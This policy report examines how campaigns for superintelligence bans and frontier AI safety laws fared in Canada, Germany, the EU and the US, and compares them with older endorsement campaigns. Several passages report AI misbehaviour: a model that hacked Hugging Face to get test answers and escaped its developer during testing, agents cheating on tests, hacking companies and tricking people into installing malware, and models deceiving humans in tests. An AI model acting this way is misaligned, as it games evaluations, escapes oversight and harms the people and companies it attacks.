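Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour testified to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee on 1 December 2025. Leahy began with the hole in the ozone layer. In 1987, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed both a nuclear arms treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals responsible for the hole. Leahy asked Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, start negotiating an international ban, and stop anyone from building it in the country. The ozone example shows that rivals can cooperate on a shared danger, but ozone was an easier case because scientists could measure the damage and manufacturers had substitutes to sell.

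The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025) records two lawmakers' questions to Alfour. Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, asked whether other countries would take the lead if Canada slowed down. With 20 seconds to reply, Alfour said no country could control superintelligence, so Canada would lose nothing by stopping. The chair then cut him off. Alfour's answer works only for someone who already accepts that control is impossible, and Hardy could reasonably have wanted more. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, found the testimony "very disturbing" and asked how much public institutes for testing AI could help. Alfour thought them important but said there had been enough warnings and it was time to act.

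In January another witness urged the same committee to prepare a treaty that the US and China might sign "when the crisis hits", according to the House of Commons of Canada transcript. Leahy also appeared before the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications (2026) in April. Andrea's list of witnesses includes Buteau, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal who also endorsed the Canadian statement.

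Andrea writes that ControlAI's work "led to" the hearings. The ethics committee adopted the motion for its AI study on 17 September 2025, only weeks after Buteau seems to have started. The campaign more likely got its witnesses into a study that MPs would have held anyway.

The committees did much less with the idea of a ban than the witnesses wanted. In April, the ethics committee's chair blamed competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship for the lack of attention to AI, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). The House industry committee, where ControlAI also testified, held its last meeting on AI on 16 June and planned to report in the autumn. Nello Giuliani, a student volunteering with the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, thought that study showed a lack of focus on AI safety. The Senate of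 Canada's human rights committee also heard from ControlAI, but the summary of its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, opens with jobs, discrimination and workplace surveillance.

The committee that went furthest was the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, which had not called ControlAI as a witness. In an interim report in June 2026, it said that many experts had warned it of an existential threat from AI approaching superintelligence. It urged the government to pass a comprehensive law on AI, with testing before release and an independent regulator, which is close to what British signatories asked for. The senators did not recommend a ban, but they listed emergency planning and global governance for superintelligence among the topics they wanted to study next.

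Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio were among the committee's 29 witnesses. Hinton told the senators that people have "no idea whether we can stay in control" of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. One committee member, Paulette Senior, signed ControlAI's statement, so the campaign may have had some influence in private. But the senators could question two of the field's founders without a campaign's help, which seems enough to explain the passage.

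### What the Canadian government did

Canada's government published its national AI strategy on 4 June, only days after ControlAI's launch, so a list of signatures could hardly have changed it. The government's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises modern privacy and online safety laws, secure government systems and "strong national AI safety capabilities", including $50 million for Canada's AI Safety Institute. None of these measures amounts to a ban. Cynthia Khoo, quoted in Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), complained that the strategy paid little attention to regulation of any kind.

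Six days later the government introduced an online safety bill that would give chatbot companies duties over harmful content. The senators on the social affairs committee welcomed it but pointed out that it wasn't meant to regulate AI in general.

Ministers had another chance in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. At a conference in Montreal, someone asked Evan Solomon, the AI minister, whether AI poses an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he said. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) also reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney wanted a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which governments and central banks coordinate financial rules. The Financial Stability Board can't compel its members to act. A similar body for AI might help countries share information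 and agree on standards, but it would be much weaker than a prohibition with inspections.

At the same conference, Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to develop a new kind of AI that is safe from the start. Campaigners can welcome the money as a sign of concern, but it also supports the hope that research can make very capable AI safe, which is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's case for a ban.

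Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, shared the panel with Solomon. He called for a wide range of people to set the rules, based on the technology as it exists and what they can foresee in the near future. He also said that figures such as a 10% chance of extinction were a "gut vibe check" that misled the public. Such figures are judgements, but that is no reason to think the true chance is small.

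### Germany

The April 2026 copy of ControlAI's German page listed one supporter out of 630 members of the Bundestag, the Social Democrat Matthias Mieves. The page was visibly unfinished and offered visitors a draft bill that ControlAI had presented to "No. 10", the British prime minister's office. The single listing is therefore weak evidence of how German lawmakers would respond to a proper launch.

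ControlAI hasn't published a separate count of German briefings. Andrea reported in March that one staffer in Canada and one in Germany had raised the two countries' combined total from about 50 to over 100 in two months. Buteau's 34 briefings in February must account for much of that increase. Canada alone had reached 100 by early May, so the German total in March was probably a few dozen at most.

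There is no sign that the campaign has had an effect in the Bundestag. Andrea listed two debates in London and the hearings in Ottawa among the group's results, but nothing in Berlin. The German government's share of LawZero's funding is more substantial than anything the campaign has obtained in Germany, and Bengio's reputation explains it better than one legislator's signature does.

### The European Parliament

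Alfour told the Canadian ethics committee that ControlAI had also engaged lawmakers in the EU, but PauseAI held the best-documented event at the European Parliament. On 23 February 2026, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, addressed members in Brussels. Fournes asked them to support pausing the development of superintelligence. About 100 people demonstrated outside afterwards.

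PauseAI's *EU Parliamentarians Acknowledge the Risk of AI* (2026) quotes four of the Parliament's 720 members. Ondřej Kolář said that "something terrible might happen" if the pace of development is not regulated, and thanked Fournes for sharing his worries. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, called loss of control a real threat. Saskia Bricmont said political momentum for a moratorium was growing. Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament, wanted a global approach and thought Europe could influence it.

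These are the members' own words, so in one respect they are better evidence of concern than a signature on somebody else's text. But none of the four, as quoted, committed to voting for a pause, and Bricmont described where politics is heading without quite saying that she wants it to go there. PauseAI reported no signatures and no proposal for a law or resolution on superintelligence. Members who meet with PauseAI are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

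Russell told them that most experts put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. Surveys usually find lower figures. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and got median answers between 5 and 10 percent, depending on the question, but they didn't ask respondents to assume that superintelligence would be built.

Fournes had a good answer to the worry that Europe is too weak to matter. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which use optics from Zeiss in Germany. Europe could therefore make it hard to train the largest models anywhere, even in countries that reject a treaty. Members didn't need to be convinced that Europe has this power, but Fournes did have to persuade them that Europe should use it and risk a quarrel with the United States.

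In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would invite the leading AI companies to discuss how Europe could support their efforts "to pace the frontier". She took that phrase from the companies and used it days after the head of Anthropic had called for a slowdown. The companies are therefore more likely to have influenced her than a meeting in February.

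### Why recruitment might differ

| Parliament | Who campaigned | Lawmakers briefed | Named supporters | Main request | Who can introduce a bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, including devolved legislatures | About 3 ControlAI advisers | 160 or more | 125 | Regulation | Any member |
| Canada | 1 ControlAI employee | 120 or more | 16, one for a whole party | Ban | Any member |
| Germany | 1 ControlAI employee | Unpublished | 1 | Ban | A party group or 5% of members |
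| European Parliament | PauseAI | One meeting | None reported | Pause | Only the European Commission, in most cases |

Party discipline is strict in Canada, probably stricter than in Britain, but members of both main parties still signed. Where members follow their party closely, winning over a whole party group, as ControlAI did with the Bloc, could achieve more than a year of individual briefings. The same approach might suit the Bundestag, where parties usually vote together. Members of the European Parliament defy their groups more easily, so recruiting them individually should be simpler, but nobody has reported a sustained attempt there.

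Members' individual powers affect what a campaign can ask them to do after they sign. Alex Sobel or a Canadian MP could on their own introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Mieves would need his party group or about 30 other members, and a member of the European Parliament would have to persuade the Commission to propose one. These limits could make signing seem pointless, or more attractive as one of the few things a member can do alone.

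ControlAI has recruited lawmakers most successfully in Canada and the UK, even though both countries have an AI industry to protect. A senior official told the Canadian Senate's social affairs committee that Canada was one of only four countries with a large language model company, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The industry could still be discouraging some lawmakers from signing, but other influences could outweigh it, since Canada is home to Hinton and Bengio and the UK is home to ControlAI.

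A bigger problem is that the four cases differ in almost every way. The British advisers asked for regulation and started at least eight months earlier, Buteau asked for a ban and could point to a British list, and the German campaign had barely begun. With only one employee in each country, it's also impossible to tell whether the country or the employee explains the results. If ControlAI sent a second adviser to Ottawa who also met 13 lawmakers a month, Canada's parliament would seem unusually open. If the second adviser met three, it would be more likely that Buteau is unusually good at getting meetings.

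## Where binding AI safety laws have passed, did endorsements come first?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have placed binding safety duties on the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. ControlAI's campaign can't have led to the EU law, which was finished before the first briefing, and its American staff have concentrated on Congress, not the states. None of the five lawmakers who led the American laws is known to have signed a statement on extinction risk beforehand, though the Future of Life Institute's list of signatories is so long that one of them could have signed unnoticed.

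| Law | Date | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | In force August 2024; these duties began a year later | Those whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, unless they show the risk is low | Test models, including by attacking them; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; guard against theft |
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Mainly those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
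| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, then amended | Similar to California | Similar to California, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026 | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus a yearly independent audit |

Only the EU law lets a regulator order a model off the market. The state laws rely on disclosure and fines, and none of the four laws bans superintelligence.

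### Three states

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, began with a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Its official backers included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Hinton and Bengio also supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics what the state should do instead.

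In June 2025 the academics recommended that companies disclose more about safety, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener reshaped his next bill, SB 53, along those lines, with support from groups such as Encode, a youth-led organisation that campaigns on AI. Anthropic endorsed the bill and Newsom signed it. Under SB 53 companies choose their own safety measures, and the state can fine them for hiding or ignoring those measures.

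SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, meaning that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model might help someone make a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. Extinction-risk campaigners worry most about a model escaping control. But a legislator can want to prevent an incident that kills 50 people without believing that AI might kill everyone.

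The sponsors of New York's bill were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science and used to work in the technology industry. The bill passed the legislature in June 2025 and was meant to stop models that cost over $100 million from causing "critical harm", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the amended law drops that prohibition and closely follows California's.

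Illinois copied this model and added an audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a company that promised little could pass easily. The audits don't start until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told the Daily Herald that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel "not by banning the technology" but by building safeguards. ControlAI's advisers make a similar comparison, with bridges and medicines, but use it to argue for a ban.

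All five lead sponsors signed *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) two months after the last of their laws. They called on AI companies to agree immediately on a way to pace development, with outsiders checking that the companies kept to it. They addressed the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They warned of "a catastrophe" but did not mention extinction.

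Newsom has since signed two more AI laws in California, which LaCasse (2026) describes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. One has the state designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither includes the shutdown requirement that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### The European Union

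The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. The draft barely covered general-purpose models until national governments added some provisions on them in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared.

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act, including its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, published a letter. They wrote that they shared some of the concerns in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, published a few weeks earlier, but found parts of it alarmist. They promised rules for very powerful AI and asked for an international summit. In June, the Parliament adopted a version of the Act with duties for developers of such models. In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in her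 annual address. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the duties with self-regulation in November, but negotiators kept binding rules in the deal they reached in December.

This example best supports the view that statements come first, since the letter and the speech both preceded the deal. It is still weak evidence that endorsement campaigns work. The twelve signatories were writing the law themselves, so they were largely announcing what they were already doing, and nobody had recruited them one by one to sign a prepared text.

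The Act's introductory notes list harms that include major accidents, disruption of essential sectors, help with weapons, and models that copy themselves or escape human control. As in California, the law includes loss of control as one of several dangers.

### Ted Lieu

One member of Congress, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on AI extinction risk and said that year that the most advanced systems "freaked out" even him. By 2024 he was co-chairing a House task force on AI and was in no hurry to regulate. He told Politico that perhaps people should be scared of frontier models, but that he couldn't legislate until somebody identified "the threat or the harm" a law was meant to prevent.

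Technology companies led by IBM and Meta had spent months telling Congress that existential danger was exaggerated and that strict rules would help China. Lieu's Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, said colleagues had become more realistic and no longer feared "an army of evil robots". Lieu's signature should have been good evidence of conviction, since he had a computer science degree and had signed early, but it didn't predict that he would propose a law the following year.

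On 23 July 2026 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a developer to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Companies would have to report incidents and keep records for investigators. They could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

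By then Lieu could point to a specific threat. That August, *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) explained that OpenAI's model had attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. "It was just trying to finish its homework," he wrote, which he thought should frighten people more than malice would. He also described how, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an export control to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline because it thought their safeguards were too weak. He complained that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that only let them do nothing or shut the models down completely.

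The bill may not cover the incident that inspired it. Some supporters, including ControlAI, describe its shutdown power as applying to deployed systems, but OpenAI's model was still in testing when it escaped. ControlAI's US director, Connor Leahy, called the bill a great step but said, "More work is needed to address the risk of human extinction."

### What other members have said

Members of Congress had begun discussing superintelligence in public before these incidents. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a June 2025 hearing on AI held by the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, said a witness's testimony had made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats" people now face, and asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected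 that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, was working on a bill to require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values.

The witness was Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on AI risk. Moran also asked questions at the hearing, about AI that automates AI research. A year later he introduced the Kill Switch Act with Lieu, and Beall's group supported it. Ro Khanna raised outside verification of safety standards at the hearing, and in September 2026 he was calling for inspections agreed with China. At least two members therefore kept working on the issues they had asked about, which is better evidence of interest than one alarming remark.

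ControlAI can't take much credit for the hearing, because it was only starting its American briefings around then. The hearing also shows that members' words may reveal little about what Congress will do. That same week, the Senate was considering a measure to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it a few days later. If it had survived, California and New York would have risked losing federal money by passing their laws.

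In April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race meant "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to the Office of Rep. Min. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund serious research on AI safety. Other members asked about sexual deepfakes, federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and how to attract AI companies to their districts. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, did not believe Congress would set sensible limits before "the house is on fire". Many attendees worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose use the company had restricted because of its hacking ability.

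ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). That is about one in six, though some briefings may have reached only aides. ControlAI now reports more than 100 briefings of members and staff since mid-2025, and over 195,000 messages from constituents to elected officials. It publishes no list of American supporters like its British one, so the share of briefed lawmakers who became supporters can't be compared between the two countries. The Kill Switch Act is the clearest sign of contact between the campaign and a federal bill, but four other groups also supported the bill, and a rogue AI agent was in the news at the time.

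### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His partner in the House is Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Some newspapers, including the Washington Examiner in *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), gave the earlier date as the introduction. But on 3 September, Sanders' office still called it "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Three weeks later, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by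 Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the two unveiling a bill that had no number yet. The Senate version is now S. 5493.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a system would count as superintelligent if it could outdo human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The wording may have become narrower during September. A post about the announcement said that the ban would cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance (reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The word "match" would have extended the ban to artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's president said that the company's Astra model, released on the day of the announcement, might already qualify as AGI.

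The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the figure the EU uses for systemic risk. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders's office compares to the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what his office calls the "corporate death penalty".

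News reports of the bill's introduction name no sponsors in Congress besides Sanders and Casar. The supporters they presented were mostly from outside Congress, including several AI company employees. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, who thought the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". A week before introducing the bill, Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that nobody from the big AI companies was due to speak. The briefing resembled ControlAI's method, except that a senator sent the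 invitations and the experts came in person.

### Would it ban today's AI?

Del Schlangen argues in the libertarian magazine Reason that Sanders and Casar's bill would ban AI models already in use. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The six listed traits include the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and the ability to hack into computers. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models can get round restrictions to hack computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own account, models already in use have at least two of the forbidden traits. Schlangen adds that people could be convicted for reckless as well as intentional violations.

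The criticism is persuasive about the precursors. Roll Call adds that the listed traits also include deceiving humans, which researchers have seen current models do in tests. A ban on possession, read literally, could also make someone a criminal for having downloaded a capable model to a home computer. ControlAI's British draft is more careful, since it would mostly require developers to take precautions against improving such skills. It is less clear whether current models also meet the definition of superintelligence. That depends on whether "human" performance means that of an ordinary person or of the best expert in each field.

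Sanders and Casar might reply that they intend to cover existing systems because they think those systems are already out of control. Their plan has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would make little sense if no current model had any. If so, the title understates what the bill does, and a legislator who supported it as a precaution against future systems would be voting to outlaw products that people use at work.

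The bill has also put off some likely allies. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, could accept a pause of several years but thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

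In an interview released on 11 November, Casar has since proposed a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. A few days earlier METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. A skinny bill would avoid most of the objections to the list of traits, but its drafters would still have to specify how much help from AI is too much.

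### A regulator that could say no

Members of Congress proposed binding AI rules before 2026. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have barred companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. The text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. Newer proposals specify in more detail who would test the models and what the government could stop. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, which appear below with the Sanders–Casar bill and the Kill Switch Act.

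| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who would check models | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | A new cabinet department | Superintelligence and its precursors permanently; other advanced development until rules exist |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Release of dangerous models; growth in capabilities beyond set limits |
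| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Release of any advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Developers report incidents | Operation of a system that can cause catastrophic harm |

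SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block models it found dangerous. Companies could keep developing AI unless the regulator had grounds to stop them, whereas Sanders and Casar would stop them first and let some resume later. None of the first three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

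SAFE comes closest to what ControlAI wants. It would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. The centre could use these powers to prohibit fully automated AI research, one of the precursors on ControlAI's list, without needing a definition of superintelligence. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Its weakness is that most provisions would take 18 months to come into effect, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

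The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections improves the prospects of such laws. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, but sponsors can reintroduce them. Lieu and Bill Foster, another Democrat, had already been preparing for a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. President Trump could still veto any bill Congress passes, and the two-thirds majority needed to override him would require many Republican votes. That favours a bill like SAFE, which already has one Republican sponsor, over a permanent ban.

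### Did alarm prepare the ground?

Campaigners could argue that loud warnings about extinction make narrower laws possible. Legislators who would never have regulated AI unprompted hear the warning, decide that it goes too far, and settle for requiring testing and incident reports. The European record fits this quite well, and so does California's, where a bill backed by the organisers of the extinction statement failed and a milder one by the same sponsor passed a year later. LaCasse, citing Semafor, reports that three senior senators, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating a safety bill in September 2026 largely because of the warning Jacob Coxon gave when he left Anthropic. Their bill was not among the three that Hashim and colleagues considered serious in December.

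In all these cases, experts raised the alarm. Hinton and Bengio supported Wiener, and von der Leyen quoted a sentence signed by scientists and company heads. Lists of worried legislators played no visible part. Lieu's signature in 2023 might have encouraged other members of Congress, but he spent the next year asking what the threat was.

The other explanation is that laws follow from incidents, well-informed sponsors and text that the two sides have negotiated. Incidents clearly matter to the current federal bills. Lieu's office tied his bill to the OpenAI and Anthropic episodes, and *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes him saying that further hacks had made the bill urgent. But they can't explain the laws already in force. The EU, California and New York acted before 2026, and the Illinois legislature had sent its bill to the governor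 by 26 June, before OpenAI disclosed its agent's escape in July. News of Mythos that spring may have helped in Illinois, but the text came mostly from other states.

Negotiation explains the enacted laws better than endorsements do. Newsom rejected a bill that major companies opposed and signed one that followed his own advisers' report. Hochul had the strictest clause removed. Illinois legislators then had a text that two governors had already accepted and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported, and hardly any of them voted against it. Knowledgeable sponsors probably helped, since somebody had to redraft these bills without removing their substance, but expertise doesn't explain why outcomes changed between 2024 and 2026, since Lieu knew as much about computers in both years.

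Expert alarm therefore probably helped get loss of control into the definitions, and bargaining got the laws passed. This is only limited encouragement for campaigners who want a ban, because companies could accept publishing a safety plan, but a company trying to build superintelligence is unlikely to support a bill that forbids it. A ban would have to pass over the industry's objections, and would need far more committed legislators than were needed in Illinois.

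## When have endorsement campaigns on other issues led to law?

Campaigners on climate, nuclear weapons and tax have also collected legislators' names, and several have collected far more than ControlAI. Of the four campaigns in the table, one got the law it asked for and two did not. The fourth wanted legislators to stop something, which is usually easier than getting a law passed.

| Campaign | What signers backed | Endorsers | Time taken | Legal result |
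|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (UK) | A motion calling for a climate change law | 412 of 646 MPs | 18 months | Climate Change Act, two years later |
| Zero Hour (UK) | A climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About five and a half years | No Act |
| Nuclear weapons pledge (Australia) | Working for the country to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons | 120 of 226 federal legislators | Nine years since the treaty's adoption | Australia has not signed |
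| Taxpayer Protection Pledge (US) | A promise to oppose income tax rises | About 280 members of Congress by 2012 | 26 years | None sought; signers voted against tax rises |

### The Big Ask

In late 2004 Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, two campaigners at Friends of the Earth, discussed why British climate policy wasn't working. The government had set an emissions target for 2010 and was likely to miss it. Worthington thought the target was also badly designed, because a country could pollute heavily for years, hit the target once and then let emissions rise again. She wanted to limit the total emitted over each five-year period. *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Carter and Childs, traces how this conversation led to an Act of Parliament. Childs helped run the campaign and may be biased in its favour, but the minister who announced the law also publicly credited Friends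 of the Earth.

Williams wrote a two-page bill in early 2005. It would have made the government cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least 3% every year and report annually to Parliament, with cuts to ministers' pay for repeated failure. Williams left out how to make the reductions so that MPs who disagreed about nuclear power could all support the bill. Friends of the Earth had previously campaigned for private members' bills, with much less success. This time it wanted the government to introduce the bill.

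The campaign began in May 2005 with the singer Thom Yorke and an early day motion, which more than 200 MPs had signed by mid-July. Local groups collected postcards from constituents, and about 200 postcards seemed to be enough to persuade an MP to sign. By comparison, ControlAI's British subscribers have sent about 15 emails per MP.

Labour ministers held out for more than a year. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, said at the start that Britain didn't need a new law. By 1 September 2006, 380 MPs had signed, well over half the Commons, and the government still had not promised a bill.

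David Cameron, who had become Conservative leader in December 2005, was using the environment to improve his party's image. Gordon Brown, who hoped to be the next prime minister, responded within weeks by inviting environmental groups to Downing Street and encouraging them to mobilise the public. On 1 September Cameron appeared beside the director of Friends of the Earth to demand a climate bill, and the Liberal Democrats' environment spokesman backed one the same day. The new environment secretary, David Miliband, had been unenthusiastic, but according to Carter and Childs he said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea". Within six weeks he announced that the government would legislate.

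The timing suggests that Cameron's support mattered more than the last 30 or so signatures. But the earlier signatures probably helped win his support, since backing the bill was less risky for a Conservative leader once many of his own MPs had endorsed it. Public concern about climate change was also growing, partly because of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*. In late October the economist Nicholas Stern warned in a report for the government that climate change could do enormous economic damage. By mid-November 412 MPs had signed the early day motion. According to Friends of the Earth, only three others had ever attracted more than 400 signatures.

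The government wrote its own bill, and Miliband recruited Worthington to help draft it. Friends of the Earth then spent two years trying to strengthen it. In June 2008 more than 80 Labour MPs called for the 2050 target to rise from a 60% cut to an 80% cut, and for the law to cover aviation and shipping. Ministers accepted both changes after their new advisory committee recommended them. They never accepted legally binding annual targets, which Miliband called "silly" because one cold winter could make the government miss them. The Commons passed the final version in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. By then more than 200,000 people had contacted their MPs, according to Friends of the Earth Europe's *World's first climate law is a victory for people power* (2008).

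Friends of the Earth had less success when it took the campaign to other European countries. The financial crisis pushed climate change down the agenda, and lobbying individual members worked badly where voters choose between party lists. The Hungarian campaign produced a draft bill that a parliamentary committee supported, but the government withdrew it just before the 2010 election.

### Zero Hour

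Zero Hour is a small group that has campaigned since 2020 for a law requiring Britain to meet its international commitments on climate and nature. The bill would also set up a citizens' assembly to advise on how to meet those commitments. Alex Sobel, one of the MPs who sponsored earlier versions of the climate bill, later introduced the bill to ban superintelligence.

The bill got its best chance after the 2024 election. At the start of each parliamentary session, officials draw 20 backbenchers' names in a ballot, and those near the top get proper debating time for a bill of their choice. Roz Savage, a Liberal Democrat, won a place and chose Zero Hour's bill. When the Commons debated it on 24 January 2025, one of its sponsors told MPs that around 200 of them supported it, including 90 from the governing Labour Party (Hansard, 2025).

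Supporters would have needed at least 100 MPs to vote for ending the debate, and then a majority for the bill itself. They nominally had enough MPs for the first vote. But government whips had threatened a three-line whip, an order to vote with the party or face punishment, according to Zero Hour's *CAN Bill*. Ministers also negotiated with Savage until the last moment, and a government statement on defence took up some of the day's debating time.

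Savage agreed not to press for a vote in return for a promise to work together. BBC News' *Climate and Nature Bill falls as MPs vote to end debate* reported that the government then proposed adjourning the debate and won by 120 votes to 7. The debate was due to resume on 11 July, but the bill was too far down that day's list for MPs to reach it. The bill was still unchanged when the parliamentary session ended in 2026, and unfinished private members' bills lapse at the end of a session.

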